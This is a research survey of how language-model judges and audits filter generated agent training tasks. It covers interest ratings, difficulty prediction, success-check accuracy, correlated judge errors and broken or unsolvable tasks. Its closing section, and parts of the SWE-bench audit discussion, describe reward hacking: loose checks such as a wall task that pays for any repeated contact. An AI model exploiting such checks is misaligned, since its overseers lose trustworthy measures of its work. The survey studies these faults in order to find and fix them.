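Judging a task takes only a call to a model, while the compute needed to measure an agent's results on it depends on how the system trains its agents. In OMNI-EPIC, each accepted task needed its own training run of about an hour. In DiCode, ten new levels share about half the simulation in a training round, so a bad level takes up roughly 5% of that round. A judge can therefore save less compute when one agent trains on many tasks at once.

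Measurement also takes time. A full run of Eurekaverse used about $15 of model calls and 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The run had five rounds, so GPT-4o received new results only about every five hours, a delay that using a judge avoids.

The four systems guard against bad tasks in different ways.

| System | Trivial or too hard | Unsolvable | Redundant | Degenerate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
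| Eurekaverse | Share of goals reached | Height limits | Prompt lists earlier courses | People wrote the reward |
| DiCode | p(1 − p) | Short run of the code | Limits on reusing a parent | Game's own rewards and achievements, plus a bonus |
| GenEnv | Target of p = 0.5 | No separate check | No separate check | No separate check |
| *From Trainee to Trainer* | Failures by grid size | People wrote the puzzle generator | No separate check | People wrote the reward |

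All four measure difficulty, but they handle the other faults mainly through rules that people wrote, or not at all. When those rules fail, the measurements can be misleading. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 71.6% of their generated environments were solvable at first and 88.3% after a round of repairs. One cause of failure was that an application lacked a tool the task required. An agent would score zero on such a task, but a generator that responded by making the task easier might not add the missing tool. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) addresses this problem by giving its generator separate information on whether a scene is physically valid, how often the agent succeeds, and what happened in individual attempts.

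None of the four experiments tested a model judge for comparison, so they show that a system can improve an agent without one, but not that a judge would not have helped. People had also decided beforehand what was worth learning, whether parkour, Craftax, a set of benchmarks or a grid puzzle. OMNI-EPIC had no such target and could not have derived one from success rates.

Some systems combine the agent's measured results with a judge's score. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for generators, 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The reward applies only to tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. Some versions weight it by a judge's score. If the weight is a multiplier, a task with p = 0.2 and a judge's score of 0.1 earns 0.08 instead of 0.8. The judge can then lower the reward for a task whose difficulty looks right but whose content does not.

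DiCode could need such a correction. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that p(1 − p) could make the system keep choosing levels decided by chance, like the coin flip. They expect this to be less of a problem in Craftax, where success depends mostly on skill, and suggest adding learning progress to the score. But they still consider distinguishing levels that lead to new skills from uninformative or distracting ones an open challenge.

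## Comparing model verdicts with people and with outcomes

A judge's score can correct a misleading success rate only if the score is right. Models that oversee generated tasks judge whether a task is interesting, whether the agent can learn it, and whether the agent has done it. Researchers can compare the first judgment with people's opinions, the second with success rates measured later, and the third with a record of what happened. OMNI's oracle test used only its own designers' labels, so the best evidence on how well models judge interest comes from studies of other material, such as mathematics problems and photographs.

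### Is it interesting?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had people and 12 language models rate the same mathematics problems. The 18 problems were eight from American school competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Sixty-three crowd workers each rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute.

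The researchers measured how much of the variation in people's average ratings each model's averages explained (R², where 1 is perfect). For ratings of interest, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, and Mistral's models did best. Two random halves of the crowd had an R² of 0.72, so the best models predicted the average opinion about as well as other people did. But there were only 18 problems, and some of the agreement was easy to reach because one problem was an addition sum that almost anyone would find dull.

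People often disagreed about a problem, and most models did not reproduce that spread. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the crowd, 12.4 between the crowd and the small model Mistral 7B, and about 21 between the crowd and GPT-5. Pooling the ratings of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance from the crowd to 9.1.

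Matching people's average verdict may not be enough, even though a judge gives only one verdict per task. If half of people would find some kind of task worthwhile, a judge that always gives the same answer will either accept all such tasks or exclude them all, while a mixed panel of models could let some through.

Some of the models also rated interest and difficulty almost identically. For the reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, the R² between the two ratings was 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A judge that rates harder tasks as more interesting would favour a bridge with a 20-metre gap and might reject the easy bridge that a beginner needs.

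The evidence is weaker for model-written problems, which are closer to what a judge of generated tasks sees. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked 30 new participants to rate a sample. Each model's problems received an average rating of about 60 out of 100. The model that agreed best with the participants had a correlation of only 0.336 (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant in this small sample. A model's agreement with people on human-written problems did not predict its agreement on model-written ones. This may be because the two kinds of problem differ systematically, as the researchers found when they compared embeddings of the texts.

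### A judge that likes everything

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed crowd workers 1,000 photographs from Flickr and asked of each, "Is this image interesting to you?" Five people answered for each photograph, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same question five times. On 92% of the photographs, at least four of the five people gave the same answer, which was nearly always yes. GPT-4o called about 95% of the photographs interesting and agreed with the majority of people on 93%.

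A program that always answered yes would have agreed with people even more often. Meta's Llama 3.2, which answered yes 99.8% of the time, matched people 97% of the time.

A bias towards yes weakens a filter because the judge has to treat good and bad tasks differently to be useful. If b is the share of bad tasks before filtering, f the chance that the judge accepts a bad task, and t the chance that it accepts a good one, then

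share of bad tasks after filtering = b·f / (b·f + (1 − b)·t)

Suppose 30% of proposed tasks are bad, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Then 29% of the accepted tasks are bad, barely less than the original 30%. If the judge accepted only 30% of the bad ones, that share would fall to 12%. In OMNI-EPIC's main training run, the judge accepted 22 of 23 tasks. The judge may have been biased towards accepting tasks, or the generator may rarely have proposed dull ones. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

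Asking which of two things is more interesting avoids the problem, because the judge can't choose both. Abdullahu and Grabner did this with 2,500 pairs of photographs, showing each pair in both orders, and found a different bias: GPT-4o chose the second image both times in 36% of pairs. They discarded those pairs. On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 74% on pairs where at least four of five people had made the same choice.

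Careless answers from the crowd workers, who earned one cent per answer and gave reasons as brief as "NEAT", may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the result suggests that a pipeline should ask for each comparison in both orders and ignore any preference that changes with the order.

### Is it learnable?

It is easier to check a model's prediction of a task's difficulty than its opinion of how interesting the task is, because agents can attempt the task. People's difficulty ratings can't replace those attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats difficulty for people and a model's expected success rate as separate prediction targets, since each model has its own strengths and weaknesses. A simulated robot has even less in common with a person than a language model does.

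The broadest comparison with measured results is by Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. They collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including programming, web browsing and mathematics. They then fitted a standard model from educational testing:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent succeeds half the time.

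Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict β without running any agent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then measured how uncertain smaller models were about each next word of that text. A statistical model combined these measurements with other features of the task. Within a benchmark, the predicted order of difficulty had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured order, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. For benchmarks that the predictor had not seen during training, the correlation was 0.23.

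In a related analysis, the predictor put two tasks in the right order about 68% of the time when they came from a familiar benchmark and about 60% when they came from an unseen one, compared with 50% by chance. Such forecasts could help rank a large set of candidate tasks, especially as Krsteski and Meyer estimate that they use 25 times fewer input tokens (pieces of text) than ten attempts per task. But they are too weak to decide whether an agent should train on a particular task. A generator that keeps producing new kinds of task also makes prediction harder, because the predictor has no results from similar tasks.

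Other studies report figures that look much better. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor with an AUC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using only information available before an attempt. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. But Krsteski and Meyer show that, on their data, even a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty has an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC to 0.806, although the predictor still can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

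A judge's forecast also depends on what it reads. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), adding the state of the code repository, the tests and the reference solution to the problem statement improves predictions of how difficult a programming task is. This favours a judge that sees the environment's code, as OMNI-EPIC's does, over one that sees only a description.

A poor forecast can still help find broken tasks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for tasks that agents fail much more often than the forecast implies. Their predictor gave one software task a roughly average forecast, but only 9% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI had already flagged the task because its description left out necessary information. Krsteski and Meyer chose this example knowing what was wrong with it, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it would work.

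### A forecast learned from experience

The difficulty β is a single number for all agents. Gaven and colleagues' system, MAGELLAN, instead uses the record of the one agent it is training to learn to predict that agent's success. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text game, and the predictor is a second copy of the same model.

1. After each attempt, the system stores the goal and whether the agent reached it.
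2. The predictor trains on the most recent results. It reads a goal, including the starting situation, and outputs the agent's chance of success.
3. The system keeps older versions of the predictor and compares their forecasts with the current one:

   estimated learning progress = |current forecast − earlier forecast|

4. The agent practises goals in proportion to this estimate, apart from a share of random goals that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

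Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises the forecast for growing another.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a game where the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. A goal is impossible if the scene lacks a necessary object. For example, an agent can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to grow plants first. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and 0.1%, about 25 goals, involved carnivores. Over eight runs of 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. A method that used such groups learned faster, but people had told it which goals were impossible.

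On goals held out from training, MAGELLAN's forecasts differed from the measured success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with human-made groups. A third method, which assumed zero success on any goal the agent had never tried, was off by 0.53. MAGELLAN's average error was highest on carnivore goals, at 0.30. Its predictor also placed a few of these goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. A predictor that learns from results can therefore still mistake a task that is too hard for now for an impossible one.

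Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they froze the language model inside the predictor and trained only the small network on top of it. In this case, what the model had learned about language in pretraining was not enough to predict the agent's success. The model had only 248 million parameters, and a larger one might have learned more. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

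### Was it done?

Faldor and colleagues tested the success checks that a model writes for OMNI-EPIC by showing 50 people the task descriptions and videos of the robot's attempts, then asking whether the robot had succeeded. The people's answers matched the checks' results 72.7% of the time.

This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because if people and the check each called 70% of attempts successful, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Faldor and colleagues don't report whether the check more often passed failed attempts or rejected successful ones. Some of the disagreements may be errors by the viewers, who spent less than a minute on each answer. But if most were errors by the check, about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, and those verdicts determine which tasks the generator treats as learned.

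One of the published tasks has a success check that is too loose. The robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the top of the wall. The code reports success if the robot touches any part of the wall, so a robot that drove into it would pass, but a person watching the video would say it had failed.

A vision-language model could in principle catch this by looking at the attempt. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues gave such models the task description, the code and one snapshot per second, and instructed them to answer "failed" when unsure. They rejected the models as too inaccurate but gave no accuracy figure, and they expected the models to improve quickly.

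By 2026, these models were much better than guessing but still unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot-arm attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 0.77, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

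The scores depended mainly on what a model had to see to judge the outcome. When the outcome was clear from which object had moved, the best models were right up to 95% of the time. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching, no model scored above 0.60. Crossing a bridge is probably one of the easier cases, though *FailBench* includes only robot arms working at a table. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not eliminate this bias. The bias may vary between models. *VISOR* (2026) found that Gemini accepted more failed attempts, while GPT rejected more successful ones.

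Training a model specifically to judge robots' attempts helps mainly on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a model on more than 52,000 recorded attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by the same type of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its AUC was 0.890, slightly below the original model's 0.900. Navasardyan and colleagues were able to compare five specialised models with their original versions, and all five had become worse across the full range of sources.

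### Why small error rates matter on hard tasks

If an agent rarely succeeds, even a fairly accurate check will report many false successes. *VeriCUA* (2026) gives error rates for a vision-language model and for model-written code, both used to check agents that operate phones and computers. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives error rates for a vision-language model that judges a robot's planned movements from a video the robot generates first. A simulator shows what the movements would really do. In one case the video shows a stapler reaching a scale, but the stapler never leaves the table in the simulator.

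The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to an agent that truly succeeds in 10% of its attempts, assuming the error rates stay the same.

| Check | Successes recognised | Failures accepted | False share of reported successes at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks, vision-language model | 69.7% | 15.4% | 67% |
| Phone tasks, generated code | 84.8% | 16.9% | 64% |
| Computer tasks, vision-language model | 75.0% | 27.9% | 77% |
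| Computer tasks, generated code | 78.1% | 25.9% | 75% |
| Robot videos, vision-language model | 64.4% | 12.8% | 64% |
| Robot videos, with a second test of the movements | 44.2% | 3.0% | 38% |

In the first five rows, most of the reported successes would be false, and the measured success rate would be wrong too. On the computer tasks, the vision-language model would mark about 33% of attempts as successful instead of 10%. A curriculum that uses p(1 − p) would then rate the task as much more suitable than it is, and the agent would earn rewards mostly for failures.

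Code written by a model was only slightly more accurate than a model looking at the screen, so OMNI-EPIC's use of code does not by itself solve the problem. Adding a different kind of evidence helped more. In *EVO-WAM*, the second test checks that the planned movements are consistent with the video, and it cut the number of accepted failures from 63 to 15 out of 492. However, the system recognised fewer than half of the real successes. This can be acceptable for training, because a missed success wastes an attempt, whereas a false one rewards the wrong behaviour. But a check this strict would also make a learnable task look harder than it is.

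### When two models agree

Developers sometimes test a judge by comparing its verdicts with a second model's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that creates training data for agents that delegate work to other agents. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote the tasks, produced the rollouts and judged them. On a random sample of 100 rollouts, its verdicts matched those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in 91 cases.

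This is far more agreement than chance would produce. GLM-5.2 passed 65% of all rollouts, and two judges that each passed 65% at random would agree about 55% of the time. The paper presents the comparison as a measure of how much the choice of judge matters, and the high agreement is good evidence that replacing one model with the other would change few verdicts.

It doesn't show that the verdicts are right. In the nine disagreements one model must be wrong, but in the other 91 cases both could be. If each judge errs at the same rate e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

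chance of agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

If the judges' errors were independent (ρ = 0), 91% agreement would mean that each judge is right about 95% of the time. If their errors were correlated, the same agreement would mean lower accuracy, about 88% at ρ = 0.56 and only 66% at ρ = 0.8. So 91% agreement could come from excellent judges or from mediocre ones that share many mistakes.

Strong models share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors correlate more among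 accurate models and among those from the same developer. None of these models was judging training tasks, so the correlation between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol could be higher or lower.

Adding more judges brings limited relief for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models were together worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from weaker open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best single judge outperformed the panel. For robot videos, where errors overlapped less, a vote among the three best models raised Navasardyan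 and colleagues' score only from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost.

Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For the pipeline in *From Procedures to Permissions*, a person could have labelled the same 100 rollouts. In the paper's one comparison with outcomes, agents trained on randomly chosen rollouts did worse than agents trained on rollouts that GLM-5.2 had passed. GLM-5.2's verdicts therefore carried useful information, but nobody knows how many of the 2,871 rollouts it passed were really failures.

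## Audits for broken, unsolvable and duplicate tasks

An audit counts the faults in a pool of finished tasks, or in a sample of it, which an experiment comparing trained agents doesn't do. An audit can find broken tasks that no agent has tried, but it doesn't show how much harm they do in training. The count also depends on whether the auditor is a person, a model, or a program that searches for a solution.

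### Websites that look finished

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, audited 500 websites that a language model had generated for training web agents. The sites covered shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each had 15 to 30 pages with a database behind them, and together they came with 6,842 tasks. The researchers sorted the defects into four types:

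- Structural: a link leads to a page that doesn't exist.
- Semantic: a price field contains "TBD" instead of a number.
- Consistency: a product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page.
- Feasibility: the "Add to cart" button doesn't respond, so no sequence of actions completes the task.

The average site had 12.4 defects. Semantic and structural defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to make a task impossible.

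One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. No agent could have completed it, although each page looked plausible. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The cart page was missing, and the "Add to cart" button changed the screen without changing the database. The success check required an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site could set that status.

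To test whether a task is solvable, a program tries every action available on the starting page, then does the same from every new state it reaches, up to a step limit. If it reaches a state that passes the success check, the sequence of actions is evidence that the task is solvable. If it doesn't, the task counts as blocked, although a longer solution might exist. The search found an executable solution for only 48.6% of the raw tasks.

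They then compared several ways of finding and repairing the defects. AutoGen is a general framework in which several model agents work together.

| Method | Tasks with an executable solution | Success rate of people | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five verifier outputs | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
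| AutoGen | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| Full verify-and-repair loop | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The fixed rules check, for example, that every page is reachable and every database field has the right type. They run quickly but miss most of the faults that block tasks. People's success rate fell after the rule-based repairs, and the paper doesn't establish why.

The full loop combines such rules with four GPT-4 verifiers, each specialising in one type of fault. When one verifier reports a defect, another rechecks whatever the defect might affect, such as the tasks that need a broken link. The system then repairs the highest-priority defects first and rechecks the affected pages. Three rounds raised the solvable share to 90.7%. A cut-down version that used about as much model text as the single verifier reached 87.4%, so most of the advantage came from how the system organised the checks.

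### Repair rates and detection rates

These methods change tasks as well as check them, so the 94.8% is not a judge's accuracy. A filter with a perfect solvability test could reach 100% by discarding more than half of the original tasks. Repair keeps those tasks but can change what they require, because it includes adding missing steps and buttons.

To test detection alone, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues checked 80 raw sites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects. The fixed rules found 39.4% of these, and 96.1% of their reports were correct. The single GPT-4 verifier found 66.7%, but more than a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The full system found 87.2% of all defects and 91.6% of the feasibility defects, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. These rates are per defect, and one task can have several.

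The loop also used a solvability search to decide when to stop repairing, so its repairs might have satisfied only that search. The researchers therefore wrote a separate search program, which found solutions for 92.9% of a sample of repaired tasks. When they replayed some of the tasks themselves, 91.7% worked. The original figure was slightly too high, but the loop did improve solvability.

Repair also helped in training. The researchers trained a small web agent and tested it on benchmarks built by others. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the agent succeeded 29.6% of the time after training on raw sites and 37.2% after training on repaired ones. Adding rewards for intermediate progress raised this to 43.8%. On tasks from WebArena, a more varied benchmark, the three figures were 12.4%, 14.7% and 18.6%, but the gain from repair alone was within the margin of error.

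The researchers put defects back into repaired sites, one kind at a time. Feasibility defects harmed learning the most, while many of the common semantic defects did little harm. A judge that minimised the total number of defects could therefore focus mostly on ones that hardly affect learning. The results don't show whether repair is better than filtering, because the researchers didn't train an agent on raw sites with the blocked tasks removed.

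### From 14,399 terminal tasks to about 3,500

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, discarded faulty tasks instead of repairing them. They started with TMax, a public collection of 14,399 generated tasks for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each task has an instruction, a prepared set of files and programs, and a test that determines the reward.

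GPT-5.4 read all three parts, without running anything, to judge whether a competent agent that followed the instruction could understand the task and pass the test. It then labeled each task "clean" or assigned it one of seven kinds of fault. It labeled 35.8% of the tasks clean. The most common fault, at 40.4%, was a test so weak that an agent could pass without doing the task. The other six kinds, which included contradictory tests, missing files, leaked answers and trivial tasks, made up the remaining 23.8%.

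GPT-5.4 next attempted each clean task twice, and the researchers dropped the tasks it failed both times.

| Stage | Tasks left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 14,399 | – |
| GPT-5.4 reads the task | about 5,150 | about 9,250 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 attempts the task twice | about 3,500 | about 1,650 (32%) |

Some faults in the collection are small but make it impossible to succeed by following the instruction. One instruction is to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, but the test accepts only a configuration that gives the port number alone. Another test compares the agent's program with a reference program that the environment never creates. In a third task, the formula in the instruction gives 0.664799, but the correct answer according to the test is 0.664815. A careful reader could spot the first two problems, but finding the third requires doing the calculation.

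An agent with a 30% chance of success fails both of two independent attempts 49% of the time, so the second stage probably removed many tasks that were hard but solvable, along with some that didn't run on the researchers' computers. This matters little for training a much weaker model, which was the aim in most of these experiments, but it would matter more for training a model as strong as GPT-5.4, because the test removes many of the tasks that such a model solves only some of the time.

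GPT-5.4's verdicts are less reliable for tasks it called clean than for tasks it called faulty. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the tasks, 15 from each category, without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but agreed on only 6 of the 15 clean ones. With so few clean tasks in the sample, the true rate of agreement on clean tasks could be from about 16% to 68%. If it is 40%, as in the sample, both models would call only about 14% of the original collection clean. No person settled the disagreements, so Opus 4.8 may have been too strict. Yao and colleagues accept that their estimate of the clean share may be too high.

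They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the filtered tasks and compared it with one trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from TMax. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average score on four benchmarks was 12.5. It rose to 17.7 with the random tasks and 19.4 with the filtered ones. The random tasks therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement seen with the filtered tasks, even though GPT-5.4 had flagged problems in most of the collection. The filter may account for less than the remaining 1.7 points, because training on the filtered tasks also included a penalty for repeating commands.

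The filter looks more valuable in a comparison across four other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On one benchmark, the average gain from training was 106% larger with the filtered tasks than with the whole collection, and on another it was 30% larger. The results for the whole collection come from TMax's developers, who used a somewhat different computing setup.

### Bugs in a thousand simulated apps

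In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated apps with ten tasks each. GPT-5 generated the apps and tasks, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. An average app has about 2,000 lines of code and offers the agent 35 tools, such as one that looks up a product. A language model judge has the narrow job of rejecting proposals such as news sites, whose value lies in articles that a simple database can't imitate.

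GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 of the apps and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively, but judged that only 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks were blocked. Many bugs leave tasks solvable because they appear only in unusual situations. The researchers examined the bugs and found that 44% concerned unusual inputs, such as missing values.

Three models of different sizes trained on part of the collection, and each failed to solve 24% to 28% of the tasks even once. If about an eighth of all the tasks in that part were blocked, as estimated, then roughly half of the never-solved tasks were possible but too hard. Removing every task with no successes would then have thrown out about one good task for each broken one.

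Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested the consistency of the judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task, which is separate from any judge that reviews the tasks themselves. Three models each judged 100 attempts five times, with the same evidence each time. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0%, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on 76.3%. Even with GPT-5.1, the reward for about one attempt in eleven could depend on which run of the judge the system used.

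Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The researchers didn't repeat the bug reviews in the same way. One reviewer, GPT-5.1, reported an average of 4.13 bugs per app, while the other, Claude, reported 2.70.

### Different code, same lesson?

To avoid duplicates, Agent World Model rejects a new app if the embedding of its description has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of an existing app. It also caps the number of apps in common categories such as online shopping. The diversity of the embeddings stayed about the same as the collection grew to 1,000 apps, which suggests that the later apps did not mostly repeat the earlier ones.

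The researchers then compared the code. One program compared the structure of functions from different apps and found no pair that reached its similarity threshold of 0.5. Another measure compares sets of names or words:

overlap of A and B = number of items in both / number of items in either

The average overlap between two apps was 0.004 for their tool names and 0.183 for all the words and symbols in their code. Some of the code overlap probably comes from the programming language and framework that all the apps share.

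The apps are not copies of one another, but they may still teach the same skills. A random sample of 100 app names includes three pet-sitting services, two marketplaces for virtual goods and two volunteer schedulers. An agent that can find a pet sitter, check available dates and make a booking may learn little from a second pet-sitting app, even if every function in it has a different name and structure. Conversely, two apps with nearly identical code could teach different skills if their tasks and data differ.

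Training gives more direct evidence. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 apps. On outside benchmarks, training on only 10 apps made the model much worse, training on 100 improved it a lot, and training on 526 improved it further. The larger collections contained something useful that the smallest did not, but we can't tell from this experiment which apps were redundant.

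Yao and colleagues divided their 3,500 terminal tasks into eight groups by the skill required, such as debugging, security or numerical work, and found considerable overlap between subjects that look unrelated. Training on four of the groups worked as well as training on all eight. Training on about 800 debugging and systems tasks gave a smaller overall improvement, but the agent still got better at data and numerical tasks it had not practised. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as inspecting the files before acting, and that the agent already has most of the specific skills. If so, a judge that measures novelty by subject would overestimate how much a new terminal task adds.

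### Tasks that people made are often broken too

These fault rates are easier to interpret next to those of tasks that people wrote and checked. The 2023 benchmark SWE-bench asks models to fix real problems from open-source software projects and checks the fixes with tests written by the projects' own developers. Many tasks turned out to be flawed, so three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a human-validated set.

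OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% (about 82 tasks). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imports a function under a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% rate applies to a selection of hard tasks, but the 82 faulty ones alone make up about 16% of the full set.

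The audit also showed that a strong agent's success doesn't prove that a task can be solved from its instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, but it had seen information about them in training. In one case, it recalled in its reasoning a parameter name that the tests required but the description didn't give. Newly generated tasks are less likely to appear in training data, but a model attempting tasks written by a similar model might make the same unstated assumptions.

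OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs, human experts had rewritten unclear descriptions to make sure the tasks were solvable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A review by model agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers working in groups of five found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

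Some broken tasks are still solvable. The best models already passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if about 30% of its tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that models pass.

Rajan (2026) reports in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the maintainers eventually repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, far more than 30%. This took 404 hours of engineers' time. Some of the changes may have been minor. Models can't yet make such repairs unchecked. In Rajan's own experiments with SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of the new tests written by a language model failed on the correct solution.

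GPT-5.4 judged 64% of TMax tasks faulty, about twice OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, but the judges applied different standards, so the figures don't show that generated tasks are twice as bad. The human audits show that careful reading, even by three experts, is not enough to find all the faults. Many became obvious only after strong models had repeatedly attempted the tasks and reviewers had examined the failures.

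### Websites, terminals and open-ended worlds

Testing solvability is harder in a simulated physical world than on a website. A program can search a website because each page offers a limited list of actions, and different routes often lead to the same state. OMNI-EPIC's robot chooses one of six actions at every time step, which gives about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences over 100 steps. Two sequences rarely end in exactly the same state because they leave the robot in slightly different positions.

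The test that Yao and colleagues used for terminal tasks doesn't transfer easily either. It relies on a strong general agent that can attempt a new task immediately, whereas OMNI-EPIC's robot would first need the training that the judge is supposed to avoid. Simple rules, such as Eurekaverse's height limits, take much less computation but catch only the most obviously impossible tasks.

The fault rates vary too much to generalize to other systems. Executable solutions existed for 48.6% of the raw website tasks, and 71.6% of the environments in *LegoEnv* were solvable before repair. In Agent World Model, the two reviewers considered about 86% to 89% of the tasks unblocked. These systems used different generators and definitions of solvable.

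The ways tasks break are more likely to carry over. A model writes the instruction, the world and the success check, and each can look reasonable even when they don't fit together. The website sold a mouse but had no way to record the order, and OMNI-EPIC's generator produced tasks that required a robot to carry objects when it couldn't hold anything. Physical worlds add faults that depend on quantities, such as a gap slightly too wide to jump or a box slightly too heavy to push.

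## Audits for rewards that can be earned without doing the task

A task that no agent can complete produces repeated failures, which may prompt somebody to investigate. If the reward or success check is too generous, attempts are recorded as successes, and the fault stays hidden unless somebody reads the code or watches the attempts. Faldor and colleagues published the code of 21 tasks from OMNI-EPIC's main training run, and two tasks that the judge let through show how such faults arise.

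### A wall, a tower and a cube

The first is the wall task, in which a robot is supposed to push a box up to a wall, climb the box and jump onto the wall. The robot can pass by touching any part of the wall, and the reward has the same flaw. Its "jump_on_wall" component gives 10 points for any new contact with the wall, at any height, and climbing earns nothing extra. The box is 1 metre wide and the platform 10 metres, so the robot can drive around the box, touch the foot of the wall, back away and touch it again for another 10 points.

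The loose check could also hide an impossible task. The box is 1 metre high and the wall 2 metres, so the robot has to jump up a metre twice. If it can't jump a metre, it can't do the task as described, but it could still pass the check.

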